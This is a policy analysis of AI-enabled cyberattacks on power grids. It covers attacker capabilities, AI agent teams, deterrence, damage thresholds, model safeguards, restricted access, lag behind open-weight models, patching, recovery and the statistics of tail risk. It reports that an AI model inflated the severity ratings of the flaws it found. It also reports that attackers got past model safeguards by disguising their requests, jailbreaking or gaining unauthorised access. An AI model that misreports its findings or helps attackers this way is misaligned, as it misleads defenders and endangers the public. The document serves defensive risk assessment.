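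Some other cyberattacks depend mainly on one capability. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studied worms that destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, and concluded that the main obstacle is finding an "elite exploit", a way to take over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Both worms relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both appeared within three months of the leak. An AI company can test directly whether its model can write an elite exploit, but testing any single skill wouldn't show whether the model could black out half the country.

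Attacking more sites also makes secrecy harder. Suppose defenders have a 2 percent chance of discovering the intruders at each site before the attack. With 10 sites, the chance that the intruders go undiscovered everywhere is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. With 100 sites, it is about 13 percent. The 2 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the sites are independent. In practice, one discovery can set off a search everywhere else, as happened after American agencies published Volt Typhoon's methods. But Volt Typhoon had stayed hidden for years before that, so secrecy is possible on a smaller scale.

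Attackers usually have the advantage of needing only one way in. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that expensive AI could increase this advantage, because an attacker can concentrate its computing on one part of a network while the defenders may be unable to afford to examine every part as closely. The advantage is smaller in a $100 billion attack, where the attackers have to succeed in a hundred places and the defenders may need to notice them in only one.

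The grid's size and variety make more work for attackers. The US has more than 7,300 power plants, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Attackers would not need to hit most of them, but they would have to learn every design used at the plants they targeted. The grid is also expanding to supply AI data centres, which gives adversaries "a growing surface of attack", according to Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, quoted in McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026). New sites give attackers more ways in, but a larger grid also has more sites that can keep working during an attack.

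### Could teams of AI agents supply the labour?

Halstead and Righetti use a scale from the research organisation RAND to sort attackers by the largest operation they can run. The estimates of how many attackers there are come from a small survey and are little more than guesses.

| Attackers | Largest operation | Budget, up to | Number of such attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | One person for several days | $1,000 | About 1 million |
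| Professional hackers working alone | One person for several weeks | $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Well-known criminal gangs, well-funded terrorist groups | Ten professionals for several months | $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| States such as Iran and North Korea | 100 specialists for a year | $10 million | 10 to 50 |
| The most capable states, such as the United States, China and Russia | 1,000 specialists for years | $1 billion | About 5 |

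GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. A criminal gang would need perhaps a hundred times as many skilled people as it has, and AI agents are an obvious substitute for the people it lacks.

The computing might be cheap. A thousand specialists who each work 2,000 hours a year do 4 million hours of work in two years. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost about $11 an hour. At that price, those hours would cost about $44 million, which many governments could afford. The estimate assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a specialist does, which could be wrong in either direction. It also leaves out parts of RAND's definition of the top level that computing cannot provide, including recruiting human sources, physical operations and access that a state has built up over decades.

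Bahrami and colleagues believe that AI can remove the main limit on cyberattacks in war, which they call the human ceiling. Analysts can study only so many targets, and teams can run only so many campaigns at once and need time to replace tools that defenders have discovered. AI agents could do more of this work without a matching increase in staff. Bahrami works for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI hacking agents, and so has an interest in this conclusion. But the limits the paper describes are much the same as the bottleneck GovAI found.

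More agents might not remove another difficulty that Bahrami and colleagues discuss. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that when attackers gain speed, intensity or control, they tend to lose some of the other two. Industroyer's makers, for example, gained speed through automation but hit fewer systems than they intended. An agent could ease this trade-off by adapting to each site. But using agents could also make control worse, since an attacker who cannot review hundreds of agents' decisions may not know what they will do.

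AI agents have shown parts of this capacity in separate incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up some of the work, but they had only one victim. The Chinese spying campaign of 2025 had about 30 targets, which is within GovAI's range of dozens, but people made the main decisions. Neither incident required the agents to understand dozens of different control systems and then act on all of them at once.

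A better test would give a group of agents one simulated utility, then 10, then 50, each with different equipment and its own defenders. Researchers could set a time for the attack and count how many utilities the agents still controlled at that time. If the agents' success rate per utility were the same with 50 targets as with one, coordination would not limit AI much. If the rate fell sharply, coordination would probably limit agents as it does human teams. The test should continue after the attack, with engineers trying to restore power and the agents trying to stop them, because GovAI's second route depends on the outcome.

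Evidence could also come from a real intrusion. Files like those Gambit Security recovered after the Monterrey attack might show a few people using agents to build separate tools for many utilities. That would be a much stronger warning than another attack on controllers that still have their factory passwords.

### What each kind of attacker would gain

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk down into four numbers:

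Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of the four numbers in this formula by half, the expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1). Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, and the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of them. No single factor explained the increase across all nine, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The team advises against using its exact results for decisions. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, and language models played the experts for the rest.

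What AI would add to a grid attack depends a good deal on the attacker. The most capable states would gain the least from extra expertise. AI could shorten their preparations, so that a government that had not spent years getting ready could still attack in a crisis. It could also let them keep access to more utilities at once. GovAI considers the overall effect on risk unclear, because these states seem to hold back for fear of the consequences, and extra capacity doesn't remove that fear.

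States such as Iran and North Korea might gain more, because AI could do the work of specialists they lack. They also have reason to fear American retaliation, but a government already at war has less to lose. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the 2026 attacks on American water systems. If it was, the attacks' small effects suggest that Iran either could not do much more or chose not to. Limited attacks can also serve a government's purpose. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Axios that infrastructure attracts state hackers because even small disruptions can have very visible consequences.

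Criminal gangs mostly want money, and a regional blackout is a poor way to make it. Nobody can easily pay a ransom on behalf of 100 million people, and the attack would draw an intense response from police and intelligence agencies. DarkSide, the gang behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, said it had only wanted money and announced within days that it was shutting down. A gang might instead threaten one utility with a small outage, or work for a government that wants to hide its own role.

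Repeated low-cost attempts would also help a gang less in attacking a grid than in its usual ransomware business. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that automation makes attacks profitable even when few succeed. That holds for ransomware, where a failed attack on one company rarely protects the next, but not for a coordinated blackout.

Terrorists may be harder to deter. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that small groups could be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. Knake's view that terrorists were unlikely to attack the grid is weaker if an AI agent can supply the skills they lack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) accepts that AI tools could make a deliberate catastrophe more likely, but expects defenders to gain expertise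 from them too. Small utilities with few specialists might gain the most.

A lone attacker would need AI to supply almost everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI could let individuals cause disruption that only governments could cause before. This would add many potential attackers. If only one in 10,000 of the million hobbyist hackers in the survey wanted to cause a blackout, that would be 100 people, compared with about five of the most capable states. Halstead and Righetti found that lone hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, so some people clearly will do widespread damage if they can. But a worm spreads by itself, whereas a single person attacking a hundred utilities would need agents that could manage nearly the whole campaign. No published test shows that agents can do this.

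### Retaliation in peace and war

Scholars give two main reasons why states have not used cyberattacks to cause disasters. One is that such attacks achieve little on their own. Martin Libicki, quoted by Bahrami and colleagues, observes that cyberwar cannot disarm an enemy or conquer territory. Cyberwar also makes a poor threat, because a government that reveals what it can do helps the target fix the weakness.

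The other reason is retaliation. A blackout affecting 100 million people would kill many of them, through failed medical equipment, heat or cold, and the attacked country could respond with missiles instead of a cyberattack. In 2022 the United States declined to promise that it would never use nuclear weapons first, partly because its competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage". A government planning a $100 billion attack on the American grid would have to take the risk of a nuclear response seriously.

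Deterrence depends on the victim being able to tell who attacked. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI could help attackers hide, which would weaken the threat of retaliation and make attacks more likely. It also warns that difficulty identifying an attacker could increase the risk of war. In Poland, investigators disagreed for months about which Russian agency was responsible, but they all suspected Russia, and identifying the country matters most for retaliation. An operation against hundreds of sites would also leave far more evidence than the one in Poland.

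War weakens these restraints, and GovAI's argument about them covers only states that are not in active conflict. On 3 January 2026, Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela. Bahrami and colleagues attribute the outage to a cyberattack, as does *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (Zonouz, 2026). So one of the world's most capable states was apparently willing to black out a foreign capital once it had decided to use force. Venezuela could do little in return, so the case is weaker evidence of how a state would treat a nuclear-armed opponent.

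Once two countries are fighting, the attacker has already accepted some retaliation. It may also want to strike early, before defenders find and close its access. This makes Volt Typhoon's presence in American networks more worrying than the peacetime record suggests.

Still, war does not make cyberattacks more effective. Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy systems at the start of its 2022 invasion, but Bahrami and colleagues say the effects were limited and recovery was quick. Russia then did much of its damage to the grid with missiles and drones. A country that cannot easily bomb the United States has a stronger reason to rely on hackers than Russia had in Ukraine. Even in wartime, though, it might avoid attacking 100 million civilians for fear that a regional war would become a nuclear one.

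### A lower threshold

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it, although OpenAI uses the same figure to define the harms it tracks. GovAI expects that a model able to help low-skilled attackers do this much damage to the grid would probably already pose more serious risks in other areas.

Someone who only wanted to cause enormous damage would probably find it easier to release a worm than to attack a hundred utilities. Halstead and Righetti think that somewhat different versions of the WannaCry and NotPetya worms could have caused around $100 billion of damage. In their model, if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months, the expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

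But safeguards against worms might not stop a grid attack. A filter that blocks requests to write exploits would do little against agents that log in with default passwords and send ordinary commands, as Booz Allen's agents mostly did.

GovAI considers a $10 billion attack on the grid qualitatively easier, and suggests that attacks of this size may be more useful thresholds for triggering safeguards. At $143 per person-day, $10 billion is equivalent to 70 million people losing power for one day. That is more than 1,000 times the Ukrainian outage of 2015, but less than twice the upper estimate for Spain and Portugal. Attackers could cause this much damage by starting a very large cascade, even if operators then restored power at a normal speed. They would not have to destroy hundreds of machines or obstruct the recovery for a week.

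The lower threshold would be hard to apply. The most capable states can perhaps already cause a $10 billion blackout, so a model that could help cause one might add very little to what they can do. An AI company would have to work out which other attackers the model helped and by how much, and existing test results do not translate into dollars of damage.

A deeper objection is that the two thresholds may be far apart only for human attackers. To hit ten times as many utilities, people need many more skilled colleagues, who are hard to find and keep quiet, while someone with a capable AI agent can run more copies of it. If agents could handle 50 utilities as well as five, an attacker might get from a $10 billion blackout to a $100 billion one mostly by paying for more computing. Safeguards chosen for the smaller attack would then be too weak.

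Models would still cross the $10 billion threshold before the $100 billion one, so the objection does not show that GovAI put the lower threshold in the wrong place, but it does mean that crossing it might give little warning of the larger attack. Unless tests show that agents get much worse as the number of targets grows, an AI company that adopts the lower threshold should choose safeguards that would also work against someone attempting the $100 billion attack.

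## Limits on AI models, hardened grids and recovery after an attack

An AI company can train its model to refuse to help attackers, close the accounts of people who try, or keep its most capable model away from the public. These measures depend on the company controlling the model, and open-weight models with similar hacking skills have been arriving four to seven months later. In the meantime, defenders can use the restricted models to look for flaws in their own software. They have found far more flaws than they have fixed, and power grid operators are among the slowest to install fixes. The damage from an attack therefore also depends on how quickly the victim can recover.

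### Refusals, filters and account bans

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with attacks. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's output, and block exchanges that look like hacking. Anthropic's Fable 5, a version of its Mythos models that went on general release in June 2026, sends some risky requests to a weaker model instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

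Anthropic invited outsiders to defeat Fable 5's classifiers. SecurityWeek reports that more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets any request past the classifiers. This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak is not easy to find. But a criminal needs help with only one attack, and in 2025 the Chinese spying group got Claude's help by disguising its requests. Newer classifiers may catch that approach more often.

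Account monitoring tends to work only after an attack has begun. The criminal who used Claude for extortion in 2025 had targeted at least 17 organisations by the time Anthropic reported banning the accounts. A ban can still cut a campaign short, but the attacker can return with a stolen login.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's main safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview was restricting who could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to fix their products before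 attackers had a comparable model.

Few of these early partners came from the power or water industries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic added both in June, when it admitted about 150 more organisations. The company expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In October it replaced the arrangement with three levels of access for vetted security professionals. OpenAI runs a similar programme.

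Outsiders can get into an AI model even when access is restricted. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Each new partner helps the defence but adds another place where outsiders could obtain a login.

A company can also withdraw a restricted model, which is useful in an emergency but causes problems for defenders who depend on it. Red Hot Cyber reported that Anthropic suddenly suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners on 12 June.

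### How long the restrictions can last

These controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run a copy on a private machine, where the developer can't monitor its use, ban users or take the model back. Users can often remove the model's refusals with further training.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated office network, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

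The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is based on different tests, so the two estimates do not show that the lag has started to grow again.

AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. If they do, and their lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November 2026. An equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the Zero Energy range in AISI's November tests, would follow between March and June 2027.

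GLM-5.3 may already be close to the first of these. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better in Z.ai's own tests of how well models exploit real flaws. However, Z.ai chose which models to compare, and Epoch's estimate puts GLM-5.3 further behind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released a smaller version but delayed publishing the full model's weights because of the hacking risk. The delay gave defenders a little more time.

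Open-weight models also have weak safeguards against misuse. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and found that it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open-weight models are cheap to run, too. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they were closest to. Attackers have started to use such tools. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents.

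Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that advances in open-weight models have made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. That seems right in the long run, but a delay of a few months can be valuable to defenders who can use the time.

### More flaws found than fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better ways of steering them and filtering out false reports.

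Much of the internet depends on open-source software maintained by volunteers, who have had a harder time fixing flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to such projects, and the maintainers had fixed 75 (14 percent). Many of the others were still within the customary 90-day deadline. But several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

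The backlog remained in September. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic had 26,153 possible flaws on record. Its detailed list showed 202 as fixed, while its summary page showed 421. Even the higher figure is less than 2 percent of the total, although the total includes minor flaws and many that nobody had yet checked.

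Garrity also found that Claude had exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticises Anthropic for withholding details and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The disagreement is partly about publicity, and Mozilla's fixes are real even if another model could have found the same flaws.

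A fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, it built working exploits from 8 of them without help. It did the same with 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had produced exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

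Real attackers already exploit some flaws within a day of disclosure. Digital Today cites two in programming tools, one exploited after 20 hours and the other after 9 hours 41 minutes. A company that installs updates once a month is far too slow to block attacks like these.

### Patching a substation

Grid equipment takes much longer to patch. Fixes for control systems need testing and planned outages, and may also need a regulator's approval. POWER Magazine's *Project Glasswing* puts the total delay at months or years. AI can help the vendor write the fix, and a leading Linux maintainer who was sceptical at first has called some AI-written patches good. But AI can't do much to shorten the wait for an outage.

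Faster exploits also matter less for equipment that waits a long time for fixes, because it was already at risk for nearly all of that time. As an invented example, suppose attackers used to need seven days to turn a fix into an exploit and AI cuts this to one. An office computer that gets the fix after eight days goes from one day at risk to seven. A substation controller that gets the fix after 180 days goes from 173 days at risk to 179, an increase of only 3 percent.

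The greater danger for grids is that AI may let more people write exploits for obscure industrial controllers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

If a utility can't patch a controller, it can make the controller harder to reach by separating the control network from the office network and the internet. POWER Magazine recommends this, along with closer monitoring and letting machines run only approved programs, but gives no measurements of how much it helps.

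Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The American water systems attacked in July 2026 had controllers on the open internet, so disconnecting them would probably have prevented much of the trouble. But AI agents got through the protected layers in Booz Allen's test plant and into the control zone. Such layers give little protection if default passwords work inside them. A clearer test would run the same agents against one plant with its networks connected, then with filtered links, and then with no links.

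New equipment is easier to protect than old equipment, and Britain needs to build about twice as much transmission infrastructure by 2030 as it built in the previous decade. Mike Sewart of Thales UK, which sells security technology, argues that buyers should insist on equipment that can be updated throughout its life. In *AI attack threat means energy grid must become cyber-resilient by design*, a December 2026 article from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, he cites the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when attackers use it. The centre also wants infrastructure operators to rehearse their response to severe attacks.

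### What the US government has done

US energy officials are using AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). The modelling could be especially useful because a utility that can't patch everything needs to know which failures would spread to other systems.

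In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to find flaws and sends warnings and fixes to government bodies and companies. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that fixes now have to arrive as quickly as flaws are discovered. His association also runs a programme, funded by the Energy Department, that assesses the security of utilities' office and control systems. Small utilities may gain more from these assessments than from access to a restricted model that they lack the staff to use.

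On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage grid. The order, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), lets the energy secretary block purchases that create an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access or disrupted supply. It covers equipment such as transformers, protective relays, large batteries and PLCs. The secretary can also order utilities to isolate or remove equipment they already have, after considering the effect on reliability and whether safe replacements are available.

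According to PV Tech's *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks*, Trump's order could affect suppliers from 24 countries, most importantly China. The order does not block any equipment until the Energy Department rules on that specific equipment, and the department has until 24 December to publish its regulations.

The order addresses back doors that a foreign manufacturer might hide in its products and does not address AI agents. It could remove one route that an agent might use, but none of the known attacks on power grids depended on such a back door. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 used stolen logins to attack local distribution companies, and the order does not cover local distribution.

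### Whether AI favours attackers

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that defenders can't keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives to automate their work and fewer obstacles to doing so. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try another target, but a utility has to test a patch before installing it because a faulty one may cut off its customers.

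Defenders may have an advantage because a flaw stays fixed. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, each one that developers find first leaves fewer for attackers to find. Developers also have the source code and can check new programs before release. This advantage is largest when both sides would find the same flaws. According to Garrity, developers had already fixed 18 of the listed flaws before Anthropic reported them, which hints that both sides might. But he does not say how many of the 18 someone else had found independently.

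Open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July, which complicates the argument for limiting them. A small company can run one without applying for access.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on how quickly fixes reach vulnerable machines. Mozilla can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to most of its users within weeks, so a head start of four to seven months helps it a great deal. A utility that waits a year for an outage to install a fix will still be running the flawed equipment when a comparable open-weight model arrives. For the next few years, AI will therefore probably do more to help attackers break into old grid equipment than to help defenders protect it. Attackers who get in may still struggle to keep the power off, because engineers can go to a substation and operate it manually.

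### Restoring the power

Operators ended the 2015 blackout in Ukraine within hours by working manually. In 2017, US regulators and NERC reviewed whether a group of American grid companies could restart the network without the computers they normally use to monitor and control it. They concluded that the companies could, but it would take longer and need more staff at the substations. The review relied on plans and discussions, so it is weaker evidence than a live test.

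The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a more realistic test in November 2018. On Plum Island, off Long Island, utility engineers practised a black start on a small isolated network while a team of hackers attacked it. In the scenario, the power had already been off for weeks. DARPA used its exercises there to develop tools for spotting false readings and for communicating without the normal networks. Spain and Portugal restarted much larger grids overnight in 2025, but without attackers interfering.

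NERC also runs GridEx, an exercise held every two years in which hundreds of organisations respond to a simulated attack. After the November 2019 exercise, NERC recommended involving telephone companies and gas suppliers more closely in restoration, since grid operators need working communications and many power plants need gas. Such exercises can expose gaps in plans and contact lists, but they can't show how long damaged machinery would take to repair.

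CISA would coordinate the national response to an attack but has no clear power to direct other government bodies, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. The article proposes a physical operations centre where officials could work together if the attack disrupted digital communications.

Replacing large transformers could be the slowest part of a recovery. They can weigh hundreds of tons, and buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more for them. Spares that suit the site shorten the wait. In March 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its industry partners moved three specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. American utilities have had an agreement since 2006 to share spares after a terrorist attack.

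A stock of spares would help much more if attackers destroyed a few transformers than if they destroyed dozens. It would also help after storms and accidents, which makes it easier to justify than a defence against AI alone. The August order could hinder stockpiling if utilities had to replace foreign transformers while new ones were scarce, which is one reason the requirement to consider replacements matters.

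### Backups that attackers can't reach

A ransomware victim can recover using a clean copy of its data, much as a utility can replace a damaged transformer with a spare. The copy has to be offline, or at least beyond the reach of the company's ordinary administrator accounts, because attackers look for backups. In a Sophos survey published in March 2024, 94 percent of organisations hit by ransomware said the criminals had tried to damage their backups, and 57 percent of those attempts succeeded.

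The median recovery cost was $3 million for victims who lost their backups and $375,000 for the rest. Of those who lost their backups, 67 percent paid the ransom, compared with 36 percent of the others. Sophos sells protection against ransomware, and companies that protect their backups probably have better security in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the backups themselves made a difference.

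When NotPetya wiped Maersk's network, a copy of the company's central directory of users and computers survived by luck, on a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. Maersk used that copy to rebuild the directory.

Offline backups should work just as well against an AI agent, because even an agent that can delete a database within minutes can't reach a disconnected disk. Utilities need offline backups of their controllers' programs as well as their office files, as the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant showed. But backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen data.

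## Why such attacks are treated as extreme-tail harms

Spare transformers and offline backups cost money every year, whether or not anyone attacks. To decide how much to spend on them, a government or company needs a rough idea of how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Hackers have never caused a week-long regional blackout and may never cause one. Analysts still take the possibility seriously because a small chance of a huge loss can cost as much on average as smaller losses that happen often.

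### Small chances and large losses

Expected loss is the average loss per year over a very long period:

Expected yearly loss = chance per year × damage

In 2024 an analyst who had worked through the Lloyd's scenario guessed that a $100 billion cyberattack on the US grid had a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of happening in any year. That implies an expected loss of $100 million to $1 billion a year. If better AI made the attack five times as likely, the expected loss would rise to between $500 million and $5 billion a year.

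These figures are based on one analyst's guess, which the analyst described as informed but subjective. The guess predates Claude Mythos Preview and the GPT-6 models. The analyst thought that AI had so far added little to the risk, but that sudden progress could quickly make the estimate too low.

In the Sophos survey, the median recovery cost for ordinary ransomware victims whose backups survived was $375,000. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about 2,700 recoveries and $100 million for about 270. Ransomware gangs claim thousands of victims a year, and some of those victims spend far more than the median. If the 2024 guess was right, the grid attack added substantially to the total expected loss from cyberattacks, but probably less than ransomware did.

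A rare disaster dominates the total only if damage grows faster than probability shrinks. The one known cyberattack that did about $10 billion of damage was NotPetya. One such attack in 30 years is a rate of about 3.3 percent a year, or an expected loss of about $333 million. The importance of a $100 billion attack depends on how much rarer it is:

| A $100 billion attack is rarer than a $10 billion one by a factor of | Chance per year | Expected yearly loss |
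|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1% | $1.1 billion |
| 10 | 0.33% | $333 million |
| 30 | 0.11% | $111 million |
| 100 | 0.03% | $33 million |

If an attack that causes ten times the loss is exactly ten times rarer, both sizes add the same amount to the expected loss. If it is only three times rarer, the larger attack adds more, and a trillion-dollar attack might add more still. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

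The first three rows span almost the same range as the 2024 guess, but this is weak support for it because a single event is a poor basis for a rate. The table also covers cyberattacks of every kind, and a grid attack has to overcome obstacles that NotPetya, which spread by itself through office computers, did not face.

### What 30 quiet years can show

Hackers have had roughly 30 years to attack utilities over the internet, and none has done $100 billion of damage to a grid. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if something has not happened in n years, its yearly chance is probably below 3/n. For 30 years, the limit is about 10 percent.

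The rule estimates the highest yearly chance p at which 30 quiet years in a row would not be surprising. If the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^30 equal to 0.05 gives p = 9.5 percent, which the rule rounds up to 10.

An upper limit of 10 percent on the yearly chance of such an attack allows an expected loss of up to $10 billion a year, at least ten times what the 2024 guess implies. The record is equally consistent with a chance near zero. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 300 years without an attack, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 3,000.

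Another common method, Laplace's rule of succession, produces a single estimate instead of a limit. It starts by assuming that every possible yearly chance is equally likely, then adjusts for the record. After 30 years without such an attack, it gives 1/(30 + 2), or about 3 percent. That is at least three times the 2024 guess. Both figures are compatible with the same history, but they rest on different starting assumptions. Someone who knows how hard it is to attack a hundred utilities at once has good reason to start with a much lower figure than Laplace's rule does.

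Both methods also assume that conditions stay the same, but for most of the 30 years no AI agent could break into a well-protected office network by itself. If only 2026 counts as evidence about attackers with such agents, the record is one year long, and the same calculation rules out only a yearly chance above 95 percent, which is too weak a limit to be useful.

An analyst can instead estimate each step of an attack and multiply the results, as Murray and colleagues did for other kinds of cyberattack. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but errors multiply too. If each of four estimates is three times too high, the product is 81 times too high.

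Very low estimates are also sensitive to mistakes in the analysis. Suppose an analyst calculates a yearly chance of 0.01 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the analyst overlooked something important and the true figure is 2 percent. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analyst is wrong.

Experts' forecasts do not narrow the range much. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps within one year or five. But an unprecedented attack can still do far less than $100 billion of damage, so his forecast may not conflict with the 2024 guess.

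### What fattens the tail

AI can increase the number of attacks without making the largest ones relatively more common. The Center for AI Safety cites a Bloomberg report, based on Taiwanese research, that Chinese state hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. If AI doubled the number of attacks of every size, the expected loss would double, but disasters would account for the same share of it. That share would grow only if something made many targets fail together.

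Shared software is one reason an attack could cause extreme harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide in a single day. Power companies also rely on shared systems, such as online platforms that control many owners' batteries, and a flaw in one popular controller exposes every plant that uses it.

A grid attack is also worse than an attack of the same size on most other industries because other services depend on electricity. Water companies need it for their pumps, and ports need it for their cranes. Hospitals have generators, but these eventually run out of fuel. In the Lloyd's scenario, the wider losses over five years are four to five times the direct losses to business.

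Losses also grow faster than the length of the outage. Dividing the five-year loss by the average resident's days without power gives about $64 billion a day in the standard version and $74 billion in the extreme one. Both figures depend on Lloyd's assumptions about trade and consumer spending, but a second week without power would plausibly do more harm than the first.

An attacker can also reuse a successful attack with little extra effort. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument about American water systems. Each system serves so few people that a human hacker would gain little from attacking it, but an AI agent that handles most of the work could make it worthwhile to attack hundreds at once.

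There are reasons to think that a $100 billion grid attack is more than ten times rarer than a $10 billion one, at least for human attackers. A cascading failure in one of North America's three grids is unlikely to spread to the others, and attacking more targets means dealing with more kinds of equipment and a greater risk of early discovery.

### Why insurers cover ransomware but avoid blackouts

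Insurers can cover ordinary ransomware because most of their customers aren't attacked in the same year. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of making a $1 million claim. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the attacks are independent, the number of claims will be between about 80 and 120 in 95 percent of years. The insurer can use that range to set its premiums and hold a modest reserve.

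If all 10,000 customers instead rely on the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that hits them all, the expected loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the attack happens, which could bankrupt it. Insurers call this a correlated loss.

Insurers exclude much of this risk. Many cyber policies do not cover failures of power, telephone or internet networks outside the customer's own systems. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A government attack that caused a $100 billion blackout would almost certainly meet that description.

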